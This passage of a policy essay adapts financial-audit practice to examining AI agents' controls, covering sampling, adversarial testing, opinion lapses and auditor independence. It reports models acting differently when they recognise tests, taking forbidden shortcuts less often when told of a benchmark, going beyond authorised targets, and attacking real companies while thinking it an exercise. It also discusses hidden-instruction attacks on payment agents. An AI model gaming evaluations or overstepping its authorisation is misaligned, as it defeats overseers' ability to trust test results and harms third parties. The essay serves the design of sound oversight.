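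These units work better together. A deployer or developer could have a material weakness if there were a reasonable possibility that its agents would cause either losses above a fixed total, whoever bore them, or an event on a published list before a control stopped them. The list might include entering another organisation's systems without permission and deleting data that nobody can restore. Whether a compensating control counts would then depend on whether the damage could be reversed. A daily review could make up for a broken preventive control if staff could undo a day's damage, but not if the money or the stolen data had already gone.

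Under this definition, the manufacturer's broken limit is a material weakness because the possible loss exceeds $10 million. Anthropic's open connection is also one because it could let a model enter other organisations' systems. A company that gave twenty customers the wrong $40 refund would meet neither condition.

No list will anticipate every kind of harm, so examiners would also need some room for judgement. The PCAOB asks what would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". For agents, this test is too generous to the company, because much of the harm falls on others. The examiner could instead ask whether a prudent person who stood to suffer the harm, such as a supplier or the owner of a nearby network, would accept the control.

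## Testing the controls and deciding when an opinion lapses

Written criteria define what counts as a failure, but an examiner still has to test for it. Financial auditors often test only a few dozen uses of a control, which can show that it fails less than about once in every ten or twenty uses. That level of assurance suits a manager's approval of invoices better than it suits controls on an agent that can do serious harm with one action. Test results also go out of date faster for agents, because the model may change several times between annual opinions.

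### From a list of risks to a tested control

Under AS 2201, an auditor examining the manufacturer's payments starts by identifying what could go wrong. The PCAOB notes that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than honest error, so an invented supplier is a bigger concern than a mistyped amount. Because AS 5 let auditors leave out controls that could not matter, the auditor might test only the controls over who can add a supplier, who approves payments above $50,000, and who compares the ledger with the bank statement.

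In the walkthrough that follows, the auditor should ask about more than the one payment being traced. An auditor following a routine invoice might ask what happens to an urgent one on a Friday evening. If urgent payments skip approval, the control's design is ineffective, and there is little point in sampling to see how well people follow it.

How the auditor tests a control's operation depends on whether a person or software performs it. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national offices of six large accounting firms and found that the firms often sample when people perform a control, but less often when software does. A manager's care may vary from day to day, so the auditor looks at many approvals. Payment software applies the same rule every time, so a few well-chosen attempts, such as payments of $49,999 and $50,001,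 can test most of the rule.

Neither method suits an agent well. An agent is software, but it may treat the same invoice differently on different days, so testing it a few times isn't enough. Sampling has other problems, discussed below.

Suppose the auditor samples 60 approvals and finds one missing. The firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed can test more items, look for another control that would have caught the problem, or conclude that the control is ineffective. Two firms said the auditor could double the sample and accept the control if no more exceptions appeared. Another said it typically does not expand the sample, because it would probably find more exceptions.

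When a sample of an agent's work contains errors, the examiner should usually look for the cause before sampling more items, since the errors may all come from one supplier's invoice layout.

### What a clean sample rules out

If a control fails at a rate p and the tests are independent, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean sample:

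95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this bound, fewer than one in twenty such samples would be clean. For large samples, the bound is close to 3 divided by n. The last column below applies the bound to the 200,000 invoices the manufacturer's agent pays in a year.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year that remain plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | Up to about 22,600 |
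| 60 | 5% | Up to about 9,700 |
| 600 | 0.5% | Up to about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to about 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | Up to about 20 |

Financial auditors work near the top of this table. The firms that gave figures in the survey generally plan for no exceptions, tolerate a failure rate of 5 to 10 percent and mostly want 90 to 95 percent confidence. Christensen and colleagues calculate that this implies samples of 22 to 59 items. The formula also assumes that the auditor picks items at random. Five of the six firms allow haphazard selection, and only one of those five said it requires a larger sample to compensate.

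One failure in 60 tests raises the upper bound on the control's failure rate from about 5 percent to about 8 percent. If the auditor doubles the sample and finds no more failures, the bound falls to about 4 percent, which is why some firms accept the control at that point.

Tolerating a 5 percent failure rate is less risky than it sounds. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, points out that a missed approval causes an error in the accounts only if the payment was also wrong. Suppose the manufacturer makes 4,000 large payments a year, 200 of them skip approval, and 40 of the invoices are false. If payments skip approval at random, only about two false invoices will get through that way. The auditor also tests the accounts directly and might find those two.

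Neither safeguard is dependable for agents. A thief who learns which payments skip approval will send all 40 false invoices that way. An examiner also has no set of accounts in which to find a deleted database later. If the agent mistakenly deleted a database once in every 10,000 actions, it would delete about 20 a year over 200,000 actions, and showing that the failure rate is even that low would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

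Running 30,000 tests by hand would cost $4 million, at twenty minutes per test and $400 an hour. Software can run them for far less. The bigger obstacle is that 30,000 tests of an agent usually provide much less evidence than the formula assumes.

### Copies that fail together

Copies of a model share blind spots, so an examiner who tests the same payment agent at five offices learns something about the offices' settings but little more about the model than from testing at one office.

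Tests built from similar scenarios have the same problem. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for it:

effective tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tests per scenario. The correlation ρ is 0 if tests within a scenario fail independently and 1 if they all pass or fail together. Suppose an examiner writes 300 scenarios and runs 100 variants of each. If ρ is 0.5, the 30,000 tests are equivalent to about 594 independent tests. A clean result then supports a bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000.

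The examiner can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because there are no failures to show whether failures cluster. An opinion should therefore give the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025 with a set of extreme tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the tests were many similar variants of three scenarios, and that the model's output often identified them as tests. Anthropic chose not to publish the full results.

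### Attackers choose the input

An auditor can estimate how often an agent fails on ordinary work by testing it on a random sample of invoices. But an attacker looks for the rare invoice that makes the agent fail and sends it repeatedly, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk from attacks.

Tests with deliberate attacks are more relevant. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of instructions hidden in outside content in an internal test, up from 96.23 percent. That is a large improvement, but about one attack in 480 still worked. If every attack had the same independent chance, then:

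chance that at least one of k attacks works = 1 − 0.9979ᵏ

The result is 19 percent for 100 attacks and 88 percent for 1,000. A thief who learned from each failure could do better, and one who kept trying the same trick could do worse.

OpenAI uses a suitable measure for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give harmful help it would normally refuse. The model succeeds only if it withstands all n attempts. An examiner could measure payment agents the same way, with n set to the number of invoices an outsider could realistically send. A company can reduce that number, for instance by blocking a sender after three suspicious invoices. The block works outside the model, so an examiner can test it like any other software rule.

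### When a model recognises the test

Test results can also mislead because a model sometimes behaves differently when it detects a test. Researchers call the ability to detect tests evaluation awareness, and developers reported a good deal of it in 2026.

Anthropic looked for signs of evaluation awareness inside Claude Mythos 5.2 as well as in its output. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found that in 43 percent of audit transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36 percent. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed such awareness in words significantly more often than earlier models. For GPT-6 Astra,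 Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples when the model reasoned at length. These measures differ, so they can't be used to rank the companies' models.

An agent may behave better when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative and deliberately chose the wording most likely to reveal a difference, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

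An examiner could be badly wrong about a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose the model takes a shortcut 34 percent of the time in real work and 7 percent of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the examiner's tests, the examiner will measure a rate of 20.5 percent. Recognition also weakens the evidence from a sample with no failures. If a model never fails a test it recognises, those tests are no evidence of how it behaves in real work. If it recognised 43 percent of 60 tests, only about 34 would count, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 5 to 8 percent. The problem could be worse, because the extreme scenarios that matter most are probably also the easiest to recognise.

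Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better than it is. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, its models attacked real companies partly because they thought the companies were part of an exercise. A model that mistakes real work for a test may be more dangerous in use than in the laboratory.

Developers acknowledge that their tests have limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. OpenAI revised its system card a few days after publication to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". That caution also applies to one of OpenAI's best results, from a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident. GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for its predecessor without production safeguards. The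 improvement is clear, but how much the zero rules out depends on the number of runs. If there were no failures in a hundred independent runs, a true rate of 3 percent would still be plausible, and after a thousand such runs, 0.3 percent would be.

An examiner can make tests harder for an agent to recognise by building them from real work. In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The flagging system in such a test can still miss misbehaviour. The examiner should also compare test results with the logs. If an agent exceeds its instructions in 1 percent of tests and 4 percent of logged jobs, the tests understate how often it does so on the job.

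A model's ability to recognize tests matters much less when software outside the model enforces the limit. If payment software rejects every unapproved payment above $50,000, it will do so whether or not the model has detected a test.

### What complete logs and deliberate attacks add

The PCAOB justifies sampling by pointing to the time and cost of examining everything. That justification is weaker for AI agents with complete logs, because a program can check every recorded action.

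But an auditor can examine every item and still miss an error. AS 2315 explains that confirming a company's recorded debts won't reveal debts it left out. Likewise, checking every payment in an agent's log won't reveal one the agent made by another route. To find that payment, the examiner has to start from the bank's records and look for each payment in the log. Even sophisticated companies need this kind of check. In October 2026, an outside review found gaps in what a leading developer's agent monitoring covered.

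Adversarial testing, in which the examiner plays the attacker, can find failures too rare for a random sample to catch. It is also an efficient way to show that a control doesn't work. The PCAOB notes that an auditor generally needs less evidence to call a control ineffective than to call it effective. If the examiner manages to redirect one payment, that may be enough evidence that the control is ineffective.

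A failed attack is harder to interpret, because it may show only that the attacker was weak. The opinion should therefore describe the testers' effort instead of reporting a failure rate. For example, it could say that two testers who knew how the controls worked spent 80 hours and sent 3,000 invoices without redirecting a payment. Without that description, a company could get a clean result by hiring poor attackers or giving good ones too little time.

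Keeping the tests secret also matters. The PCAOB already tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that clients can't predict them. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further for AI, recommending that companies agree not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without consent. Auditors could also plant distinctive data in the tests to help detect whether a model was later trained on them. Without such precautions, a deployer might adjust its agent's instructions until it handled last year's test invoices perfectly, without learning whether it could handle this year's.

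### Repairs just before the date

A Section 404 opinion covers controls as of the last day of the fiscal year. Suppose the manufacturer's approval step is broken from January until the company repairs it on November 1. If the new version has run long enough to test, the auditor doesn't have to test the old one for the opinion on controls. A sample of 60 approvals from November and December could support a clean opinion, even though the control failed for most of the year. Management may have to disclose the change to its controls, but readers could easily miss its importance.

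The rule makes sense for accounts because it gives companies a deadline for repairs, and because investors mainly want to know whether they can trust the current annual report. A company that can't wait for the next annual opinion can ask an auditor to report on whether a previously disclosed weakness still exists, under a separate standard that an SEC document lists as AS 6115.

A repaired control must operate long enough to show that it works, but automated controls on agents can meet this requirement too easily if the examiner counts only runs. A repaired monthly reconciliation takes months to run even a few times, while a repaired payment check may run hundreds of times in a day, so the examiner could approve a repair made on December 30 by year end. The examiner should also require enough calendar time to include a busy payday, a software update and a change of staff.

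The whole-year opinion suggested earlier would avoid rewarding late repairs, but it would need more tests. If the manufacturer used four models during the year, a sample of 60 spread evenly over them would give 15 tests of each. Even if all 15 were clean, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 18 percent. The examiner would need 240 tests to give each model the usual 60.

Auditors often test some controls before year end and update the results later. For a low-risk control, the PCAOB accepts that asking staff whether anything has changed might be enough. Asking staff would be a poor way to update a test of an AI agent, because they may not notice a change in how the model behaves.

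### Three releases in five months

Anthropic's 2026 releases show how quickly an annual opinion could become outdated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9. The company released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of Fable 5.2 on November 9. The table follows an imaginary deployer that adopts each version on its release date and has a fiscal year ending on June 30.

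| Date | Event | Model the opinion describes |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2026 | The opinion's reference date | Fable 5, in use |
| August 29, 2026 | The examiner publishes the opinion | Fable 5, still in use |
| September 1, 2026 | The deployer adopts Fable 5.1 | One version behind |
| November 9, 2026 | The deployer adopts Fable 5.2 | Two versions behind |
| June 30, 2027 | The next reference date | – |

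For three days after publication, the opinion would have described the model in use. By November 9 it would have been two versions behind, with almost eight months left until the next reference date. A deployer could delay switching, but only while the developer still offered the old version.

A newer model may not be safer in every respect, so an older model's test results can't be assumed to apply to it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did at least as well as Opus 5 in every reported test of hidden instructions. But when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

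New facts can also undermine an opinion even when the model has not changed. In its assessment of Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. An examiner who signed an opinion in June would not have known about those incidents.

Financial auditing only partly addresses such changes. Before signing, an auditor must ask about anything that happened after year end. An auditor who later learns of a problem that already existed at the report date must consider whether it would have changed the opinion. But a change the company makes after the report doesn't make the opinion wrong. Auditors cover that case only with a standard warning to readers that controls may become inadequate when conditions change.

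The PCAOB also lets auditors carry forward some test results, a practice called benchmarking. If software performs a control and the auditor verifies that it hasn't changed since the last test, the auditor can rely on that test for another year. The auditor must still test the company's general controls over program changes and periodically repeat the original test. For an AI agent, benchmarking is well suited to a spending cap but poorly suited to the model itself.

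Even an unchanged cap can stop working when the model changes. The PCAOB gives the example of an automated control designed for positive amounts, which fails when negative amounts begin to appear. Similarly, the manufacturer's approval rule tacitly assumes that the agent pays each invoice in a single payment. If a new model splits an $80,000 invoice into two payments of $40,000, neither will need approval. After a change of model, the examiner should check whether the agent has begun to use its permissions in a new way.

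### When a changed agent needs a new opinion

Suppose the manufacturer installs a new model on October 1 that follows hidden instructions more readily than the old one. A regulator could respond in several ways.

| Approach | When it would respond | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual opinion as of December 31 | When the examiner tests the model, perhaps months later | A fault that the company repairs before December 31 |
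| Review triggered by a change or incident | After the review, perhaps several weeks later | A change that nobody reports |
| Findings that lapse | On October 1, before anyone has found the fault | A change that the listed conditions don't cover |
| Evidence before each action | Before the first false payment, if the check covers bank details | An action outside the check, or false evidence |

*Frontier AI Auditing* combines the first three by timing each review according to how quickly its subject changes. An auditor might examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would continuously monitor for changes in settings and behaviour. Each finding would list the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse when any of them changed. The paper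 points to aviation, where a company must seek an amendment to its approval if its activities change enough.

For the manufacturer, a list of conditions might look like this.

| Finding | It lapses if |
|---|---|
| Payment software blocks unapproved payments above $50,000 | Someone changes the rule, or the agent gains another way to pay |
| The agent resists hidden instructions in invoices | The model version, its instructions or its tools change |
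| The log records every payment | The agent gains a new tool or set of credentials |
| Managers check held payments properly | The number of payments per manager rises well above the tested level |

If an opinion had separate findings, a new model wouldn't cancel all of it. But the company would need a way to detect the change, and a developer might alter a model without changing its name. Deployers could contractually require developers to give each version a fixed identifier and announce changes in advance.

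*Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that there is no agreement on which changes should require a new review. If the threshold is too high, companies will describe large changes as minor, and if it is too low, a company might delay an urgent security fix to avoid losing its clean finding. A regulator could let urgent fixes take effect immediately and give the company a few weeks to have them tested.

Frequent lapses could also leave readers without a valid finding for much of the time. If the imaginary deployer needed three weeks to retest each new Claude model, its finding on hidden instructions would have been invalid for 42 of the 153 days from June 9 to November 9, or 27 percent of the time. The deployer could avoid most of that gap by using the old model for payments while the examiner tested the new one.

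### Evidence that expires in minutes

A lapsed finding warns readers but doesn't stop the agent. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* instead attaches an expiry time to each signed statement that an agent must collect before a high-risk action. The program that decides whether the action may proceed rejects any expired statement.

Before a payment of $60,000, for instance, one source might confirm the supplier's bank details at noon, with the confirmation valid until 12:05. If the agent presented it at 12:06, the program would refuse the payment. Replacing the agent's model wouldn't invalidate this check, because it concerns the bank details and not the agent's reasoning.

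The main weakness is that facts can change between the check and the action. If the supplier's account closed at 12:02, a payment at 12:04 would still go through. A shorter validity period reduces this risk, and a second check just before payment reduces it further, but neither removes it. The program also can't verify whether a signed statement is true. If thieves took over the source that confirms bank details, every false payment would arrive with valid evidence, so one failure could affect thousands of payments.

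An agent could also do harm through a series of steps that each pass the check. For example, it might make twenty legitimate-looking payments to a supplier that the company never meant to use. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* acknowledges this limit and suggests having people review unusual patterns. An examiner would need to test that review, the security of the signing keys and the independence of the sources, because the program can't verify any of these itself.

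The number of checks would limit how widely a company could use the method. Three statements for each of the agent's 200,000 payments would mean 600,000 checks a year. If the manufacturer required statements only for its 4,000 large payments, it would need 12,000 checks. The small payments would then depend on spending limits and later review, so a regulator would have to cap their combined total as well as the size of each one.

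## Choosing, paying and inspecting the auditors

Every test of agent controls depends on an examiner who is willing to report a failure. Under Section 404, a company picks its auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire another firm the next year, so an auditor who gives an adverse opinion may lose the client. Congress limited this conflict of interest in 2002 but did not remove it. The best evidence on removing it comes from pollution audits in India, where auditors reported much more honestly once they stopped depending on the factories they inspected.

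### What Enron paid Arthur Andersen

In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. A partner who refused to approve Enron's accounts would have put all $52 million a year at risk.

Enron supplied less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. The firm had little reason to risk its reputation for one client, but the partners who served Enron had far more to lose. PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis, in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, recalled reports that Andersen's partners had gained stronger personal financial incentives and that its local offices had become more independent. Both changes made it harder for the firm to enforce its standards. A regulator checking an AI examiner's independence should therefore ask how much the firm, each office and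 each partner earn from a client.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed the relationship in several ways:

- An auditor can no longer sell its audit clients most kinds of consulting, such as designing their financial software or running their internal audit.
- A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, hires, pays and oversees the auditor. It must also approve any other services the auditor sells, such as tax advice.
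- The lead partner must hand the client to a colleague after five years.
- If a member of the audit team becomes the client's finance chief, the firm can't audit that client for a year.

The company still chooses and pays its audit firm, and it can keep the same one indefinitely. Some conflict of interest probably remains, since Rice and Weber found that, after the Act, companies reported fewer of their known weaknesses when they paid their auditor more for other services.

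Relying on independent directors makes more sense for accounts than for AI agents. Directors represent shareholders, who lose money when accounts are false, so they have reason to want a strict auditor but less reason to want one who looks for harm to outsiders. Many deployers, such as the payroll firm with twelve employees, may have no independent directors.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to hire and pay its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test new auditing rules for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They applied the new rules to 233 randomly chosen factories out of 473 and left the other 240 under the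 old ones.

The new rules changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory couldn't pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so they didn't lose income by reporting a violation.
- Other technical staff revisited a random sample of the factories and measured the same pollutants again. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings they would cover.
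- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. Independent measurements put the share at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented or adjusted them.

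Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules and not from better auditors.

The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread among factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely.

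Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than any study of Section 404, because the two groups of factories were alike on average before the rules changed. But the researchers introduced the new rules together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. A legislator who copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect.

New rules also have less to correct in American auditing. Auditors there face lawsuits and inspections, and nobody has shown that they falsify results on anything like the scale seen in Gujarat. A new market in AI examinations, with no licences and little history of enforcement, might at first resemble Gujarat's audit market more than America's.

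The biggest difference is in what the auditors check. A second team can measure a chimney a few weeks later and compare the numbers. It can also send a $60,000 test payment to see whether the manufacturer's software still blocks it. But two honest examiners could disagree about whether managers review payments carefully enough, and a bonus for agreeing with the back-checker might teach examiners to guess its conclusion. Back-checks on AI agents should concentrate on tests with a definite result.

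### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. Its inspectors mostly review auditors' files instead of retesting companies' controls. *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a 2026 speech by a PCAOB board member, reports that the PCAOB inspected more than 200 firms in 2025 and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits.

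The most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts or the controls. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives these rates for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
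| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These rates don't represent ordinary audits, because inspectors choose most files for their risk and only some at random. A deficient audit also doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

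EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Earlier trends pointed to a combined rate of 14 to 17 percent for 2025, and Kramer estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation alone would produce the drop from 20 to 8 percent. A firm can contest draft findings before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final ones, both in private. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but concedes this is speculation.

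The suspicion is reasonable because the PCAOB has come under political pressure. The SEC has removed four of the PCAOB's five board members and cut its budget, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and that its fines halved to about $17.6 million. None of this shows that anyone softened an inspection report. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, which could reflect better auditing across the industry or a more lenient inspector.

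An overseer of AI examiners could make such doubts easier to settle by publishing how many findings its staff proposed, how many it dropped and why. It could also re-examine a random sample of audits, chosen the same way each year, so that the rate of findings could be compared across years.

There is better evidence that introducing inspections helped. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) compares companies that inspections began to affect at different times. Once inspections affected a company, its share price reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings, as it should if investors trusted the figures more.

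### Controls inside the audit firm

An audit firm needs controls of its own, such as a second partner's review of difficult judgements. QC 1000, a PCAOB standard due to take effect on December 15, 2026, requires a firm to identify what could make its audits unreliable, respond to those risks and check each year whether its responses work. The firm must send the result to the PCAOB within 60 days of its evaluation date. Section 404(a) places a similar duty on companies. QC 1000 will replace standards that the profession wrote before the PCAOB existed and that the board adopted as a stopgap in 2003 (Federal Register, 2024).

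In September 2026, before its quality control standard QC 1000 had taken effect, the PCAOB (2026) dropped the standard's requirement for an outside check on a firm's quality controls. Firms auditing more than 100 companies would have had to bring in at least one independent person to evaluate their significant judgements (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*). The amended standard also requires a firm that finds a flaw in one audit to look for it in others only if the flaw is serious enough to undermine the audit opinion. The SEC approved the changes on November 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*), and QC 1000 will still take effect in December (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*).

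Dropping the outside check matters because the public seldom learns about flaws in a firm's quality controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps inspectors' criticisms of those controls secret unless the firm fails to fix the flaws within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG.

Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on these quality controls and use individual audits mainly to check whether the controls work. Inspectors now judge a whole firm from a non-statistical sample of its audits. The board member who gave the inspection totals supports more attention to quality control, but warns that reviews of individual audits may have improved auditing the most. The warning seems right for AI examiners. Inspectors would learn little from a new firm's quality manual before they had seen several of its examinations, and a flawed examination is easier to recognise than a flawed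 management system.

### The complaint about paperwork

Many auditors think that inspections reward documentation more than good judgement. An auditor who correctly judges a valuation to be sound but records little of the reasoning may get a worse result than one who fills in every form without thinking. *US Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process*, based on interviews with 20 experienced auditors, found that wanting a clean inspection had changed how they worked. They obeyed the PCAOB mainly from fear of enforcement and did not greatly trust it. Some users of the inspection reports also think the findings need sorting. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair addresses the board’s credibility problem* reports that former Yahoo finance chief Ken Goldman asked the board at an April 2026 meeting to separate genuine errors from "paperwork issues".

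The PCAOB has long rejected this description. In guidance for audit committees, quoted in Accounting Today's *PCAOB Offers Advice to Audit Committees on Inspections*, it objected to auditors who called a finding a "mere documentation" problem and insisted that its findings were serious. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes that the board was equally sceptical of auditors who attributed a finding to a difference in professional judgement.

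The inspectors have a good argument, because someone who arrives months later can't tell unrecorded thinking from no work. If a firm could answer every gap in its file by saying that the team had done the test, inspections would catch almost nobody. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, a survey of 170 inspectors in 20 countries, also reports effects of inspection ranging from better documentation to the removal of partners, although the inspectors were judging their own influence.

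Both sides could be right, because the dispute arises when inspectors read files instead of repeating tests. An inspector can't repeat last year's stock count once the goods have gone. A test on an AI agent is often easier to repeat if the company keeps a copy of the agent's settings, tools and model version. An inspector could then send the same 3,000 test invoices and compare the results, so the examiner would need to write down less. Inspectors would still need records to check judgements, and to check tests on models that a developer has withdrawn.

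Repeating tests needn't take many people. In the earlier example, examiners spent 3 million hours a year on 5,000 deployers. Repeating 5 percent of that work would take 150,000 hours, or about 94 full-time inspectors.

### Who could examine AI agents now

Nobody knows how many people are qualified to examine AI agents, because no regulator has defined what an examiner must know. The same example would require about 1,900 qualified examiners. The six companies that signed the White House accord have to find auditors by the end of December 2026.

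Accounting firms know how to test a control over a year and have rules on independence. But many also sell advice on AI, and a firm that designed the manufacturer's payment controls should not examine them. Security firms know how to break into systems, but a break-in test doesn't show whether a control worked all year. AI evaluation organisations understand models best but are small, and some don't want the role. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that METR, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, sees itself as a research organisation, not an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that such organisations work together through subcontracts or consortia. For the manufacturer, an accounting firm might test the approval step while a security firm attacked the agent with false invoices.

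A register of AI examiners should list how many examinations each firm completed in the past year and how many trained staff it has, because a large number of registered firms would not prove that there was enough capacity. caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026) relays PCAOB figures showing that 863 of the 1,444 firms registered with the PCAOB, or 60 percent, do none of the audits the PCAOB oversees.

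Published work on AI audits offers few models of independence. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and reviewed the 58 that dealt with auditing AI as part of a larger system, which is how an agent works. Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and nearly 75 percent used an internal approach. Fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard. The review is weak evidence about what companies do today, because about two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and the search ended in November 2024. It more strongly suggests that a regulator can't simply adopt a method that researchers have already tested.

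*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to supervise the new profession. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine, use standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Some of the coauthors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain from more auditing, but most of these safeguards would restrict auditors.

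Government approval would give the body legitimacy, but the PCAOB's recent history shows the risk of letting one agency replace the board and cut its budget. Examiners and companies may then wait for a friendlier board instead of improving. Fixed terms for board members, and a levy that the agency can't reduce within the year, would better protect an AI overseer.

### An AI auditor with the agent's blind spots

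Because people are scarce, examiners will probably use AI agents to examine other agents. An auditing agent that runs on the same model as the manufacturer's payment agent will share that agent's blind spots, regardless of who pays for the audit.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, model this with a correlation between the two agents' errors. If each misses a share p of faults and the correlation is ρ, then:

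chance that both miss a fault = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose 1,000 invoices contain faults, and the payment agent and the auditor each miss 10 percent of them. The payment agent lets 100 through. If the two agents' errors are independent, the auditor catches 90 of those and misses 10, or 1 percent of the original 1,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so 55 faulty invoices get past both.

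Adding more auditors that run on the same model hardly helps. Ghanem and Al-Bander separate the faults that every copy misses from those that each copy misses independently. In this example, every copy misses the same faults, about 5.3 percent of the total, and each copy independently misses 5 percent of the rest.

| Auditors checking the agent's work | Faults missed, same model (correlation 0.5) | Faults missed, independent errors |
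|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 5.5% | 1% |
| Two | 5.3% | 0.1% |
| Ten | 5.3% | Almost none |

By another measure in the paper, any number of auditors with a correlation of 0.5 amount to at most two independent opinions. If an attacker searches for invoices that deceive the shared model, the correlation on those invoices could be close to 1.

Using another company's model should help, though perhaps not much. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which the votes of nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. Under their formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.44. If auditing agents were equally correlated, switching to another family would reduce the share of faults missed only from 5.5 to 4.9 percent. Judging text is a different task from finding bad payments, so the true figure could be better or worse.

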